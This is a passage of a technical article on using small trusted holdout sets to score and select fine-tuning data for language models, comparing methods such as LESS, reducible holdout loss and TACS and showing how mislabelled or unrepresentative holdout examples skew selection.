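# Can a small holdout set reliably steer the selection of training data?

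## What holdout-guided selection does and how it can mislead

Holdout-guided data selection is a method for choosing examples to fine-tune a language model on. The examples come from a candidate pool, a large collection of possible training examples of uneven quality. A procedure called a selector scores each candidate by how much training on it should improve the model on the holdout set, a small set of trusted examples that papers also call the validation, query or target set. Training then uses only the highest-scoring candidates, or uses all of them but gives more weight to those with higher scores. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats the first option as a special case of the second, since leaving a candidate out is the same as giving it zero weight.

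Holdout-guided selection works to the extent that whatever improves the model on the holdout set also improves it on the inputs it receives in use. The holdout set has to represent all of those inputs with a few thousand examples, and sometimes only five.

### Fine-tuning and the candidate pool

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large general corpus. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adjusts the model's parameters towards a particular task or style of answering. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction with a reference response. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each reference response by lowering a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.7 for a response with probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01.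 The model's loss on a set of examples is the average penalty over that set.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred by a judge and the other rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model, and needs no separately trained reward model.

Human annotators or other models produce both kinds of data in bulk, and much of it is poor. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs in such datasets are noisy. Good examples are also scarce in specialised fields. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in medicine, where a few clinician-validated cases define what the model should do, but the biomedical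 text available for training is far larger and noisier. Law looks similar, with few expert annotations and a large number of documents.

Training on the whole pool exposes the model to bad examples, which teach bad answers, and to many good ones that are unrelated to the target task. Training on the trusted set alone leaves the useful pool examples unused. As Zhang and colleagues note, a set that small also often leads to overfitting, where the model learns the peculiarities of those examples. One can also train on both at once with a weighted sum of the two losses. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) calls this direct mixing and criticizes it for treating every pool example alike, whether the example helps or hurts performance on the trusted set.

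The holdout set can be small because it only guides which examples are selected, while the training data itself comes from the larger pool. Zhang and colleagues used between 1,000 and 10,000 holdout examples, depending on the dataset. In a comparison in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the selector GREATS used five validation examples per task.

Selection sometimes works better without a holdout set. Chen and colleagues built a selector that checks each candidate against the others in its batch instead of against a holdout set. It did better than GREATS on single tasks, where the training and test data share a source. GREATS did better on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, where the validation examples carried information that the pool lacked. A holdout set is most valuable where the pool least resembles the target, but the pool then offers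 little evidence that could reveal a bad holdout set.

### The objective wanted and the objective computed

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write down both the goal of selection and its practical substitute. Let $D$ be the candidate pool, $S$ a subset of it, and $B$ the selection budget, the number of candidates to keep. Let $\theta_S$ stand for the model's parameters after training on $S$, and $\ell(\theta_S; z)$ for the loss of that model on an example $z$. The goal is the subset whose trained model has the lowest expected loss on the deployment distribution $P_{\text{dep}}$, the inputs the model will meet in use together with the answers wanted for them:

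$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B} \ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{dep}}}\big[\ell(\theta_S; z)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this, because the deployment inputs have not arrived yet. The substitute is the average loss on the $m$ holdout examples $h_1, \dots, h_m$:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B} \ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta_S; h_j)$$

Solving even the substitute exactly would require one training run per possible subset, and a pool of only 100 examples with a budget of 10 has about 17 trillion subsets. Selectors therefore estimate each candidate's contribution with a score, which introduces its own errors. Perfect scores would lead the selector to $\hat{S}$, but $\hat{S}$ can still be a poor choice for deployment.

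To see where the two objectives part, define three losses for a model trained on $S$, besides its deployment loss $L_{\text{dep}}(S)$:

- $L_{\text{hold}}(S)$, its expected loss on the holdout distribution, the source from which the holdout examples can count as draws, with correct answers throughout;
- $\bar{L}_m(S)$, its average loss on the $m$ actual holdout inputs, again with correct answers;
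- $\hat{L}_m(S)$, its average loss on those inputs with the labels they really carry, some of them wrong.

The selector minimises $\hat{L}_m$, and the distance from there to the deployment loss splits exactly:

$$L_{\text{dep}}(S) - \hat{L}_m(S) = \underbrace{L_{\text{dep}}(S) - L_{\text{hold}}(S)}_{\text{different distribution}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{hold}}(S) - \bar{L}_m(S)}_{\text{finite sample}} + \underbrace{\bar{L}_m(S) - \hat{L}_m(S)}_{\text{wrong labels}}$$

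A gap of this kind does no harm if it is the same for every subset. If the holdout questions are all harder than the deployment questions by the same amount, the measured loss is too high for every $S$, but the ranking of subsets doesn't change. If the gap varies with $S$, some subsets look better on the holdout set, relative to the others, than they really are, and minimising the measured loss tends to pick them.

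The difference in distribution arises when the holdout examples come from a convenient source, an older period or a narrower group of users. Collecting more examples from the same source does not reduce it. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to a similar difference the cases where lower validation loss did not come with better results on other tests.

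Sampling noise, the chance difference between a sample and its source, shrinks as the holdout size $m$ grows. It is a worse problem here than in ordinary measurement because the selector optimises against one fixed sample, and so tends to pick subsets that happen to suit those particular $m$ examples.

If a holdout example has a wrong label, the selector gives higher scores to candidates that teach that wrong answer. Errors in the trusted set can therefore let in the noise that selection was supposed to filter out of the pool.

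Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on test loss that separates some of these effects. One term is the Wasserstein distance between the holdout set and the test set, which is roughly the smallest average distance the examples in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. This term does not depend on the subset chosen, so no selector can reduce it. Wrong holdout labels also affect it, because the distance covers labels as well as inputs. Another term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of holdout examples, so quadrupling the holdout set halves it.

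The bound is more useful for understanding which factors matter than for planning a selection. Its proof assumes a bounded loss, but negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. It also measures the distance between two finite sets, so part of that distance is due to chance. A small distance between the chosen subset and the holdout set does not by itself guarantee a good result, since the chosen examples may be noisy or the pool may lack examples of the skills the task needs.

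### Why a validation set consulted once is safer

Machine learning developers have long used held-out data to check a finished model, training on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on the rest. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, this is sound because the held-out examples had no influence on the model, so the model is independent of them. The measured accuracy may be too high or too low by chance, but it is not biased in either direction, and a standard confidence interval accounts for the error. Once the held-out examples help shape the model, that independence is lost and the interval is no longer valid.

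Their experiment shows that a holdout set can mislead even when it has little influence on selection. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split the points equally into a training half and a holdout half. No classifier can do better than 50% on such data. A simulated analyst computed each attribute's correlation with the label and kept the attributes whose correlation had the same sign and passed a threshold in both halves. The analyst then took the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training half and combined them by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout half but only 50% on fresh data.

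The analyst used the holdout half only to decide which attributes to keep, never to fit anything, but thousands of these small decisions inflated the measured accuracy by 13 points.

A selector is in a similar position, with training examples in place of attributes. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each of the 100,300 training examples received a score that depended on the holdout set. The comparison is limited because holdout examples used only for scoring affect the model through the choice of real training examples, and a language model does not turn each choice directly into a vote. So the 13 points do not predict the inflation in fine-tuning, which depends on the size of the holdout set and on how selective the selector is. But the error is in the same direction, so after selection the holdout score is likely to overstate the model's performance.

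In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues also included the holdout examples in the training data, so that the baselines without reweighting could learn from them too. This makes the comparison fair but leaves the holdout loss useless as a test, and they measured results on separate test sets. Anyone who selects data this way similarly needs an audit set that plays no part in selection or tuning.

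Independence protects against only part of the gap. A validation set with wrong labels, or from the wrong source, gives a misleading figure even on first use. If the set is used only for evaluation, the model is unaffected and a better test can still correct the figure. But when the same set is used to select training data, its flaws affect the model itself, and correcting them means selecting data and training again.

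### An example with advice and refusals

Suppose an assistant receives requests for advice, which it should answer helpfully, and harmful requests, which it should refuse. The holdout set is 90% advice requests and 10% harmful requests, but in deployment the split is 60% to 40%. Selection raises the advice score from 70 to 80 and lowers the refusal score from 80 to 60, where higher scores are better.

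| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Advice score | 70 | 80 |
| Refusal score | 80 | 60 |
| Holdout average (90% advice, 10% refusal) | 71 | 78 |
| Deployment average (60% advice, 40% refusal) | 74 | 72 |

The developer sees a gain of seven points on the holdout set, where the average rises from 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71 to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78. In deployment, the average falls from 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74 to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72, so users get a model that is two points worse.

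The ten points gained on advice outweigh the twenty lost on refusals only if advice makes up more than two thirds of requests. The holdout set and deployment fall on opposite sides of that threshold. This mismatch is the only problem, since every label is correct and the scores contain no sampling noise. Adding ten thousand holdout examples in the same 90 to 10 proportion would increase confidence in the wrong choice without changing it.

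The average also gives a failed refusal the same weight as a piece of bad advice. If failed refusals do more harm, the true loss is larger than two points.

The numbers are made up, but there is evidence for the trade-off. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on a task can weaken a model's existing safety behaviour, and that too much safety training can make it refuse requests it should answer. Jung and colleagues call unintended changes outside the target task off-target drift. They explain the risk by noting that the parameter changes that most improve the target task may be the same ones to which another behaviour is sensitive. In that case, a selector that looks only for the largest improvement on the target will pick examples that cause those changes.

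In the invented case, a developer who looked at the two scores separately would have caught the problem, but the evidence from a holdout set of 100 would be weak, with only two more failures among ten refusals. If the holdout set contained no refusals, there would be no refusal score to check.

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, acknowledge the danger among their limitations. They caution that if the holdout set is noisy or unrepresentative, generalisation to unseen data may suffer "even if alignment appears strong", but they do not present this as an experimental finding. In a test with school mathematics problems, they set aside 1,000 high-quality examples as the holdout set and deliberately corrupted 40% of the remaining training examples.

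In that sentence, "alignment" means how close a model's responses come to the target answers in a test set. Elsewhere the word often refers to whether an AI system acts on its developers' intentions or behaves safely. Zhang and colleagues measured closeness by having GPT-4o, a language model, compare the responses of two models and choose the one nearer in meaning to the target. For one dataset, the holdout and test examples both came from questions about sports, and for another, both came from a baking forum. A high win rate in these comparisons is good evidence that selection has moved the model towards the target answers, but it doesn't show how the model now handles a request that it should refuse.

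## How candidates are scored against the holdout set

The direct way to score a candidate is to train the model on it and measure how much the holdout loss drops. For a pool of 270,000 examples, that means 270,000 separate training steps, each followed by a pass over the whole holdout set. Selectors instead use estimates that take less compute. Most of them estimate this drop, so a flaw in the holdout set affects the scores whichever of these methods is used. The methods differ in how many candidates a bad holdout example affects, and how strongly.

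### The dot product of two gradients

The gradient of the loss on an example is a vector with one entry per model parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. For a candidate $z$, the gradient is $g_z = \nabla \ell(\theta; z)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of parameters. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest form of training, one step on $z$ moves the parameters a short way against this gradient, to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_z$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

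If the step is small, the loss on a holdout example $h$ changes almost linearly, and the first term of a Taylor expansion is enough:

$$\ell(\theta'; h) \approx \ell(\theta; h) + \langle \nabla \ell(\theta; h),\ \theta' - \theta \rangle = \ell(\theta; h) - \eta\, \langle \nabla \ell(\theta; h),\ g_z \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Averaging over the $m$ holdout examples gives the drop in holdout loss from one step on $z$:

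$$\text{drop} \approx \eta\, \langle \bar{g},\ g_z \rangle, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla \ell(\theta; h_j)$$

The learning rate is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the dot product. The holdout set affects the scores only through its mean gradient $\bar{g}$, in which each of the $m$ holdout examples has weight $1/m$.

Take a model with two parameters. The mean gradient over deployment requests is (1, 1), but a small holdout set gives (1, 0.1). Two candidates have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

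| | Candidate (1, 0) | Candidate (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the deployment gradient (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product with the holdout gradient (1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.1 |

The two candidates are equally useful in deployment, but one scores ten times as high as the other. If the pool has plenty of both kinds, selecting the top scorers will fill the budget with the first kind, and the model will learn almost nothing of what the second kind teaches.

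Different problems could produce the figure 0.1. Nine of ten holdout examples might have the gradient (1, 1) while the tenth, with a wrong label, has (1, −8). A gradient that long is plausible because a model that already knows the right answer gives the wrong one a low probability and so has a high loss on it. Or every label might be right but the source too narrow, with nine examples at (1, 0) and one at (1, 1). Chance can cause a similar error. Suppose one deployment request in ten has the gradient (1, 10) and the rest have (1, 0), which again averages to (1, 1). A random holdout set of ten will include none of the rare requests about 35% of the time, and the second candidate will then score 0.

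### LESS

A working selector has to extend this from one step to a whole training run. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, did so for instruction data with the following score for a candidate $z$ and a holdout example $h$:

$$\text{Inf}(z, h) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_i; h),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

The sum runs over $N$ checkpoints $\theta_i$, copies of the model saved after each pass through the training data, and $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate during pass $i$. The checkpoints of the final training run depend on data that the selector has yet to choose, so Xia and colleagues instead use checkpoints from a warmup run of four passes over a random 5% of the pool. The choice of warmup data can change which candidates score highest.

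The term $\Gamma(z, \theta_i)$ replaces the candidate's plain gradient because developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. A step on $z$ therefore doesn't point exactly along $g_z$. The holdout examples keep their ordinary gradient because the model is never trained on them.

The gradient of a response is the average of the gradients of its tokens, the word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. This average tends to be a shorter vector for longer responses, so a plain dot product favours short responses, which made the trained models markedly worse. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that the score depends only on their directions. The correction doesn't change the relative scores in the two-parameter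 example, where both candidates have length 1 and their cosines with (1, 0.1) are about 0.995 and 0.0995.

Computing a gradient for every candidate takes the most computation. To reduce it, Xia and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. For a pool of about 270,000 examples, the gradients still took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor and 17.7 GB of storage. However, a developer can reuse them for new target tasks, and scoring the pool against a new holdout set takes under a minute. The gradients can also come from a smaller model than the one that will train on the selected data.

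The holdout sets in these experiments were tiny. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, supplied five examples per subject, 285 in all. BBH, a set of reasoning problems, supplied 69, and TyDiQA supplied nine, one per language. LESS averages the holdout gradients within each subject or language, scores each candidate against each average, and keeps the highest score.

Taking the highest result makes a bad example more harmful. TyDiQA has only one example per language, so an example with a wrong answer in Bengali supplies the whole gradient for Bengali, and a candidate can be selected just for matching it. On MMLU, four other examples dilute the error, but perhaps not by much. LESS averages the raw gradients before normalising, so an example with an unusually long gradient dominates its subject's average, and a wrong label is a likely reason for a long gradient.

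Even a few good examples can carry a lot of information. Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 56.2 on TyDiQA after training on the selected 5% of the pool, compared with 52.7 for a random 5% and 54.0 for the full pool. On MMLU and BBH, the selected 5% beat the random 5% but fell short of the full pool. All three tests draw on the same benchmarks as the holdout examples, so the results give little evidence about how well selection works when the holdout examples don't match the test.

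The scores also treat candidates as independent. As Xia and colleagues point out, two identical candidates each get full credit, though the second copy probably adds less than the first. If a holdout error gives one candidate a high score, all its near-duplicates in the pool get a high score too.

### Reducible holdout loss

Mean gradients are not the only route to the drop in holdout loss. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, derive it from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one thing given another to the probability the other way round. Let $D_t$ be the data the model has trained on so far, $H$ the holdout set with inputs $x_H$ and answers $y_H$, and $z = (x, y)$ a candidate input with its answer. Then

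$$p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t, z) = \frac{p(y \mid x; D_t, H)\ \ p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t)}{p(y \mid x; D_t)}$$

This assumes that an input without its answer carries no information about the answers to other inputs. Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into losses, with $L$ for the total loss over the holdout set:

$$L(H; D_t \cup z) = L(H; D_t) + \ell(z; D_t \cup H) - \ell(z; D_t)$$

Zhang and colleagues print the first term on the right with a minus sign in their version, where Bayes' rule gives a plus. The slip leaves the rankings unaffected, because that term is the same for every candidate. Rearranging gives the score:

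$$s(z) = L(H; D_t) - L(H; D_t \cup z) = \ell(z; D_t) - \ell(z; D_t \cup H)$$

The left-hand difference is the drop in holdout loss from training on the candidate. The right-hand difference is between the candidate's loss under the current model and its loss under a model that has also learned from the holdout set, so it can be computed without training on the candidate.

That second model still takes a lot of compute, so Mindermann and colleagues use approximations. They train with ordinary gradient descent instead of exact Bayesian inference, train the second model on the holdout set alone, and make it smaller than the main model. At each step, the method scores a large random batch and trains the main model on the top scorers. When it draws ten candidates for each one it keeps, scoring takes about 3.3 times as much compute as the training step, though other machines can do the scoring in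 parallel. On Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy. All 40 training runs used the same small holdout model, which was only 62% accurate.

When the holdout set is good, the score filters the pool sensibly. A candidate the model has already learned scores low because its loss is already low. A candidate with a randomly wrong label scores low because its loss stays high even after training on the holdout set, where nothing predicts a random error. Unusual inputs also score low, since the holdout set contains few examples like them.

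Mindermann and colleagues justify this last effect by assuming that the holdout set comes from the same distribution as the training data. Their holdout sets were also large, with half of the training images in one case and a tenth of Clothing-1M in another. In fine-tuning, the holdout set may be small and from another source. An input can then be rare in the holdout set but common in deployment, and the same effect lowers the scores of the candidates that would have taught the model to handle it.

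Errors that the holdout set shares with the pool have the opposite effect from random ones. In terms of probabilities, the score is

$$s(z) = \log \frac{p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t, z)}{p(y_H \mid x_H; D_t)}$$

so it measures how much more probable the candidate makes the holdout answers, right or wrong. Suppose a holdout answer gives the daily dose of a drug as 40 mg when the correct figure is 4 mg. One candidate repeats the 40 mg figure and another gives 4 mg. The current model assigns these two answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, and learning from the holdout set shifts them to 0.4 and 0.5.

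| | Before holdout training | After holdout training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate with the wrong dose | 0.1 | 0.4 | log(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39 |
| Candidate with the right dose | 0.8 | 0.5 | log(0.5 / 0.8) = −0.47 |

The numbers are invented, but the formula gives the same signs whenever training on the holdout set makes the wrong answer more probable and the right answer less probable. The score is working as designed, because training on the wrong candidate would lower the holdout loss by making the recorded holdout answers four times as probable.

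### Holdout examples in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues avoid training a second model. A language model can adapt its answers to examples placed in its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability known as in-context learning. They use it as a stand-in for holdout training:

$$s_{\text{ICA}}(z) = \ell(y \mid x; \theta_t) - \ell(y \mid x, H; \theta_t)$$

The current model computes both losses, the first on the candidate alone and the second on the candidate with holdout examples placed before it. A whole holdout set rarely fits in a prompt, so the selector uses only the three holdout examples nearest to the candidate. To find them, it converts every example into an embedding, a vector that places texts with similar meaning close together. In tests, using one, five or ten examples produced slightly worse models than using three.

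By default, the scores come from a single pass before training starts. Within each training batch, the selector rescales them so that the lowest-scoring candidate gets weight 0 and the highest gets weight 1, even if their scores are close.

In a test with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the in-context method added about 1.5% to the running time of fine-tuning, compared with about 10% for reducible holdout loss. Scoring took 800 seconds with either method, but reducible holdout loss needed another 5,400 seconds to train its holdout model. The resulting models were about equally good. GPT-4o judged the in-context method's answers closer to the target 45.5% to 56.7% of the time, depending on which of the 24 comparisons was used.

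A bad holdout example affects fewer candidates here, because it enters a candidate's score only when it is among the three nearest examples. It strongly influences those scores, since it is one of only three demonstrations, and the candidates it affects are the ones on its own subject. An example with the wrong dose of a drug would appear in the prompt only for candidates that mention the drug. If the holdout set doesn't cover a candidate's subject, the search still returns three examples, however distant, so a candidate for refusal training might be scored using three pieces of cooking advice. Its score would then reflect whether cooking advice makes a refusal more predictable, which has little to do with the candidate's value as training data.

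### Brief training on the holdout set

The dot product in the first derivation is symmetric. If a step on the candidate lowers the holdout loss by $\eta \langle \bar{g}, g_z \rangle$, then a step on the holdout set lowers the candidate's loss by about the same amount. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use this to score every candidate from a single round of holdout training:

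$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[\ell(\theta; h_j) - \ell(\theta_z; h_j)\big] \approx \ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_H; z)$$

Here $\theta_z$ is the model after a step on the candidate, and $\theta_H$ is the model after a step on the holdout set. Computing the left side requires a separate model for each candidate. Computing the right side requires one brief round of training on the holdout set and two passes over the pool to measure losses. It doesn't require gradients for individual candidates.

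In their experiments, the pool held 36,864 examples and the holdout set 1,024. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a base model for one pass on 4,096 random pool examples.
2. Copy it, and train the copy for one pass on the holdout set at a tenth of the learning rate.
3. Measure how much the loss on each remaining candidate differs between the two models.
4. Repeat from the base model for four passes in total, and average the differences.

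The final selection takes half its examples from the top scorers and, in the main experiments, the other half at random. In four of five set-ups with instruction data, this gave a lower loss than LESS on new examples from the target dataset.

The procedure computes the change in log-probability for each token of the response, then averages the changes as they are, by absolute size, or with decreases set to zero. If one token's log-probability rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, the three scores are 0, 1 and 0.5. Only the plain average follows from the derivation. Averaging absolute sizes gives a high score to any candidate whose token log-probabilities change a lot after holdout training, even if they fall. A wrong answer in the pool can therefore score high because training on a correct holdout set made it much less probable.

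The classical influence function is a standard statistical estimate of how one training example affects a fitted model. Jain and colleagues also prove that a version of their score matches this function when the model is at a strict minimum of its training loss. They acknowledge that fine-tuned language models are unlikely to meet that condition, and they prove a similar match for a simplified linear model with more parameters than training examples.

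LESS and Train on Validation both start from a model that has trained on part of the pool, so errors in the pool influence where the scoring takes place. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, remove that influence with a method called TACS. It trains the base model for a short time on the holdout set alone, saves the model after the first pass ($\theta_1$) and at the end ($\theta_T$), and scores each candidate by the relative fall in its loss:

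$$s(z) = \frac{\ell(\theta_1; z) - \ell(\theta_T; z)}{\max\{\ell(\theta_1; z),\ \varepsilon\}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. A candidate whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 scores 0.5, while one whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.0 scores 0.25, even though its loss falls by more. The comparison starts after the first pass because early training may mostly teach the format of the answers. The in-context score has no such correction, so a candidate may score well partly because it is laid out like the holdout examples.

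TACS used 69% fewer GPU-hours than LESS and 53% fewer than Train on Validation, and stored less than 10 MB of candidate data. Its two saved models can score any number of pools for the same target.

This independence from the pool makes the method more dependent on the holdout set, which determines both the scoring models and the direction of change they measure. To check how long to train, Yang and colleagues split the holdout examples into a training part and a test part, then look for settings where the gradients of the two parts align more with each other than with those of a fixed set of general instructions. This guards against learning the peculiarities of a few examples, but it can't detect an error or gap shared by both parts.

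Their analysis of a simplified linear model also allows a direct comparison with the two-parameter example. In that model, each kind of candidate corresponds to a vector $u$, the change in parameters that would suit it best, and holdout training moves the parameters by $v$. Measuring distance in the ordinary way, the TACS score becomes

$$s(u) = 1 - \frac{\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

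The score is highest, at 1, when $u$ equals $v$. With $v = (1, 0.1)$, the candidate (1, 0) scores 0.99 and the candidate (0, 1) scores −0.81, a wider gap than under the dot product, which gives 1 and 0.1. A candidate at (1, 1), which points in exactly the direction deployment requires, scores about 0.6. The formula penalises movement away from the holdout direction. This helps if that direction is right, but in this case it penalises just what the holdout set missed.

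### Bilevel reweighting

Other methods adjust the weights of candidates while the model trains. They treat selection as two nested problems. The inner problem trains the model on weighted candidates, and the outer one chooses the weights $w$ that give the lowest holdout loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta^*(w); h_j) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} w_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

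Solving this exactly would mean training to the end for every set of weights, so practical methods simulate only a step or two of training. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Holtz, Weng and Mishne, 2022) applies a common scheme to image classifiers that must withstand deliberately altered images. The training loop makes a trial update with the current weights, measures the resulting model's validation loss, and works backwards to find how each weight affected that loss. It then corrects the weights, discards the trial update and makes a real one with the corrected weights.

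The correction turns out to be familiar. A trial update moves the parameters to $\tilde{\theta} = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of candidate $i$, so the effect of one weight on the holdout loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_H(\tilde{\theta})}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \langle \nabla L_H(\tilde{\theta}),\ g_i \rangle$$

where $L_H$ is the mean holdout loss. Lowering that loss means raising each weight in proportion to the dot product between the holdout gradient and the candidate's gradient. Jenni and Favaro (2018), in *Deep Bilevel Learning*, had already reached a similar result in closed form for small batches of training images:

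$$w_i \propto \frac{\langle \nabla L_H(\theta),\ g_i \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert^2 / \hat{\lambda} + \hat{\mu}}$$

The constants $\hat{\lambda}$ and $\hat{\mu}$ control how much the weights depend on gradient length and how unequal they can become. In the two-parameter example, both candidates' gradients have length 1, so the constants cancel and the normalized weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. Using the deployment gradient would give each candidate a weight of 0.5.

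Bilevel methods share the weakness of gradient alignment, and a bad holdout example pushes the weights the same way in every outer update that includes it. Over many updates, the weights can also overfit to the quirks of a small holdout set.

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning. It trains a second network, with 50 million parameters, to score texts, rather than storing a weight for each example. A softmax function turns the scores in each batch into positive weights that sum to 1. An inner language model makes two updates with these weights, and the outer loop measures its loss on held-out text and traces that loss back through both updates to adjust the scoring network. Using eight inner models, each with 400 million parameters, provides a steadier signal. Once trained, the scoring network filters a dataset by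 dropping the lowest-scoring texts.

Training the scoring network took about 58.4% of the computation needed to train one billion-parameter model, so filtering saves computation overall only if several models use the filtered data. On the lowest-quality dataset, filtering reduced the computation needed to match an unfiltered billion-parameter model by up to 46.6%, excluding the computation used to train the scoring network.

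These gains can't be carried over to a small trusted set. Calian and colleagues had plenty of held-out text, and it came from the same dataset as the training text. With only a few hundred holdout examples, a learned scorer might spread errors further than a separate weight per candidate would, because it applies any rule it learns from a bad example to every text with similar features.

### Matching the holdout set by distance

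A selector can also work without estimating the loss, by representing every example as a vector and picking candidates close to the holdout examples. Nayak and colleagues separate the choice of representation from the rule for picking. They compare three representations, all with cosine similarity: the gradients from LESS, a weighted average of the language model's internal activations, and embeddings from an off-the-shelf sentence encoder. The gradients take the most compute because each needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. The other two need only a forward pass, and the sentence encoder is usually a much smaller model.

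One study tested whether distance from the holdout set predicts holdout loss by ranking the pool by distance, dividing the ranking into tenths and training Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each tenth. When distance was measured with gradients, holdout loss rose steadily with distance. With the other two representations, the relation was weak or inconsistent, and on some tasks the most distant tenth gave the lowest loss.

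Gradients are the best of the three methods at finding data that lowers the holdout loss, but a lower loss did not guarantee better answers, even on tests of the same task. In the nearest tenth, the sentence encoder's selections led to better test performance than the gradient-based ones on four of five tasks, despite a much higher holdout loss.

Xia and colleagues use one Bengali question to show what the representations capture. Word matching and internal activations both returned other Bengali texts, from tasks such as detecting hate speech. LESS returned an English question that, like the Bengali one, had to be answered from a given passage.

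The effect of wrong labels probably also depends on the representation. A sentence encoder is likely to place "4 mg" and "40 mg" close together, so correcting a wrong dose in the holdout set would hardly change the selection. For the same reason, the encoder can't separate a candidate with the right dose from one with the wrong dose. Gradient-based scoring can, but it ranks candidates higher when they match the holdout set's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

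The rule for picking then decides how much of the selection budget a single bad holdout example can claim.

| Rule | How it picks candidates | What one wrong holdout example can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy round-robin | For each holdout example in turn, take the nearest remaining candidate | An equal share, such as 5 of 500 places with 100 holdout examples |
| Doubly greedy | Rank candidates by their similarity to the closest holdout example | Any number of places, if many candidates match it closely |
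| KNN-Uniform | Give equal credit to the nearest few candidates of each holdout example, and take the highest totals | Few places, if other candidates are near several holdout examples |
| KNN-KDE | As KNN-Uniform, with less credit for near-duplicates in the pool | Few places, and fewer still for repeated copies of an error |
| Unbalanced optimal transport | Match the two sets at the lowest total cost, with a penalty for leaving examples unmatched | Possibly none, if it lies far from everything else |

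Nayak and colleagues proposed the last rule partly so that selection could ignore outliers. With gradient representations, it gave the lowest holdout loss on three of five tasks, while the doubly greedy rule, which comes from LESS, gave the highest on three. Ignoring outliers protects only against isolated errors, since a mistake that recurs across the holdout set does not look like an outlier. It can also reduce coverage. If the holdout set contains a single refusal among a hundred requests for advice, that refusal is an outlier too, and the rule may select no training examples that match it.

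## Choosing what the holdout set should represent

Whether one refusal in a hundred is too few depends on what the holdout set has to represent. A selector uses the set to rank candidates, so the set is representative enough if the resulting ranking roughly matches their order of benefit in deployment, even if the set differs from deployment in other respects. Ranking mistakes matter most near the cut-off for the selection budget, because swapping two candidates far above it doesn't change which ones are selected.

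For gradient scores, the condition can be exact. Let $g_{\text{dep}}$ be the mean gradient over deployment cases, and write the mean holdout gradient as $\bar{g} = c\,g_{\text{dep}} + r$, with $c > 0$. The score of a candidate is then

$$\langle \bar{g}, g_z \rangle = c\,\langle g_{\text{dep}}, g_z \rangle + \langle r, g_z \rangle$$

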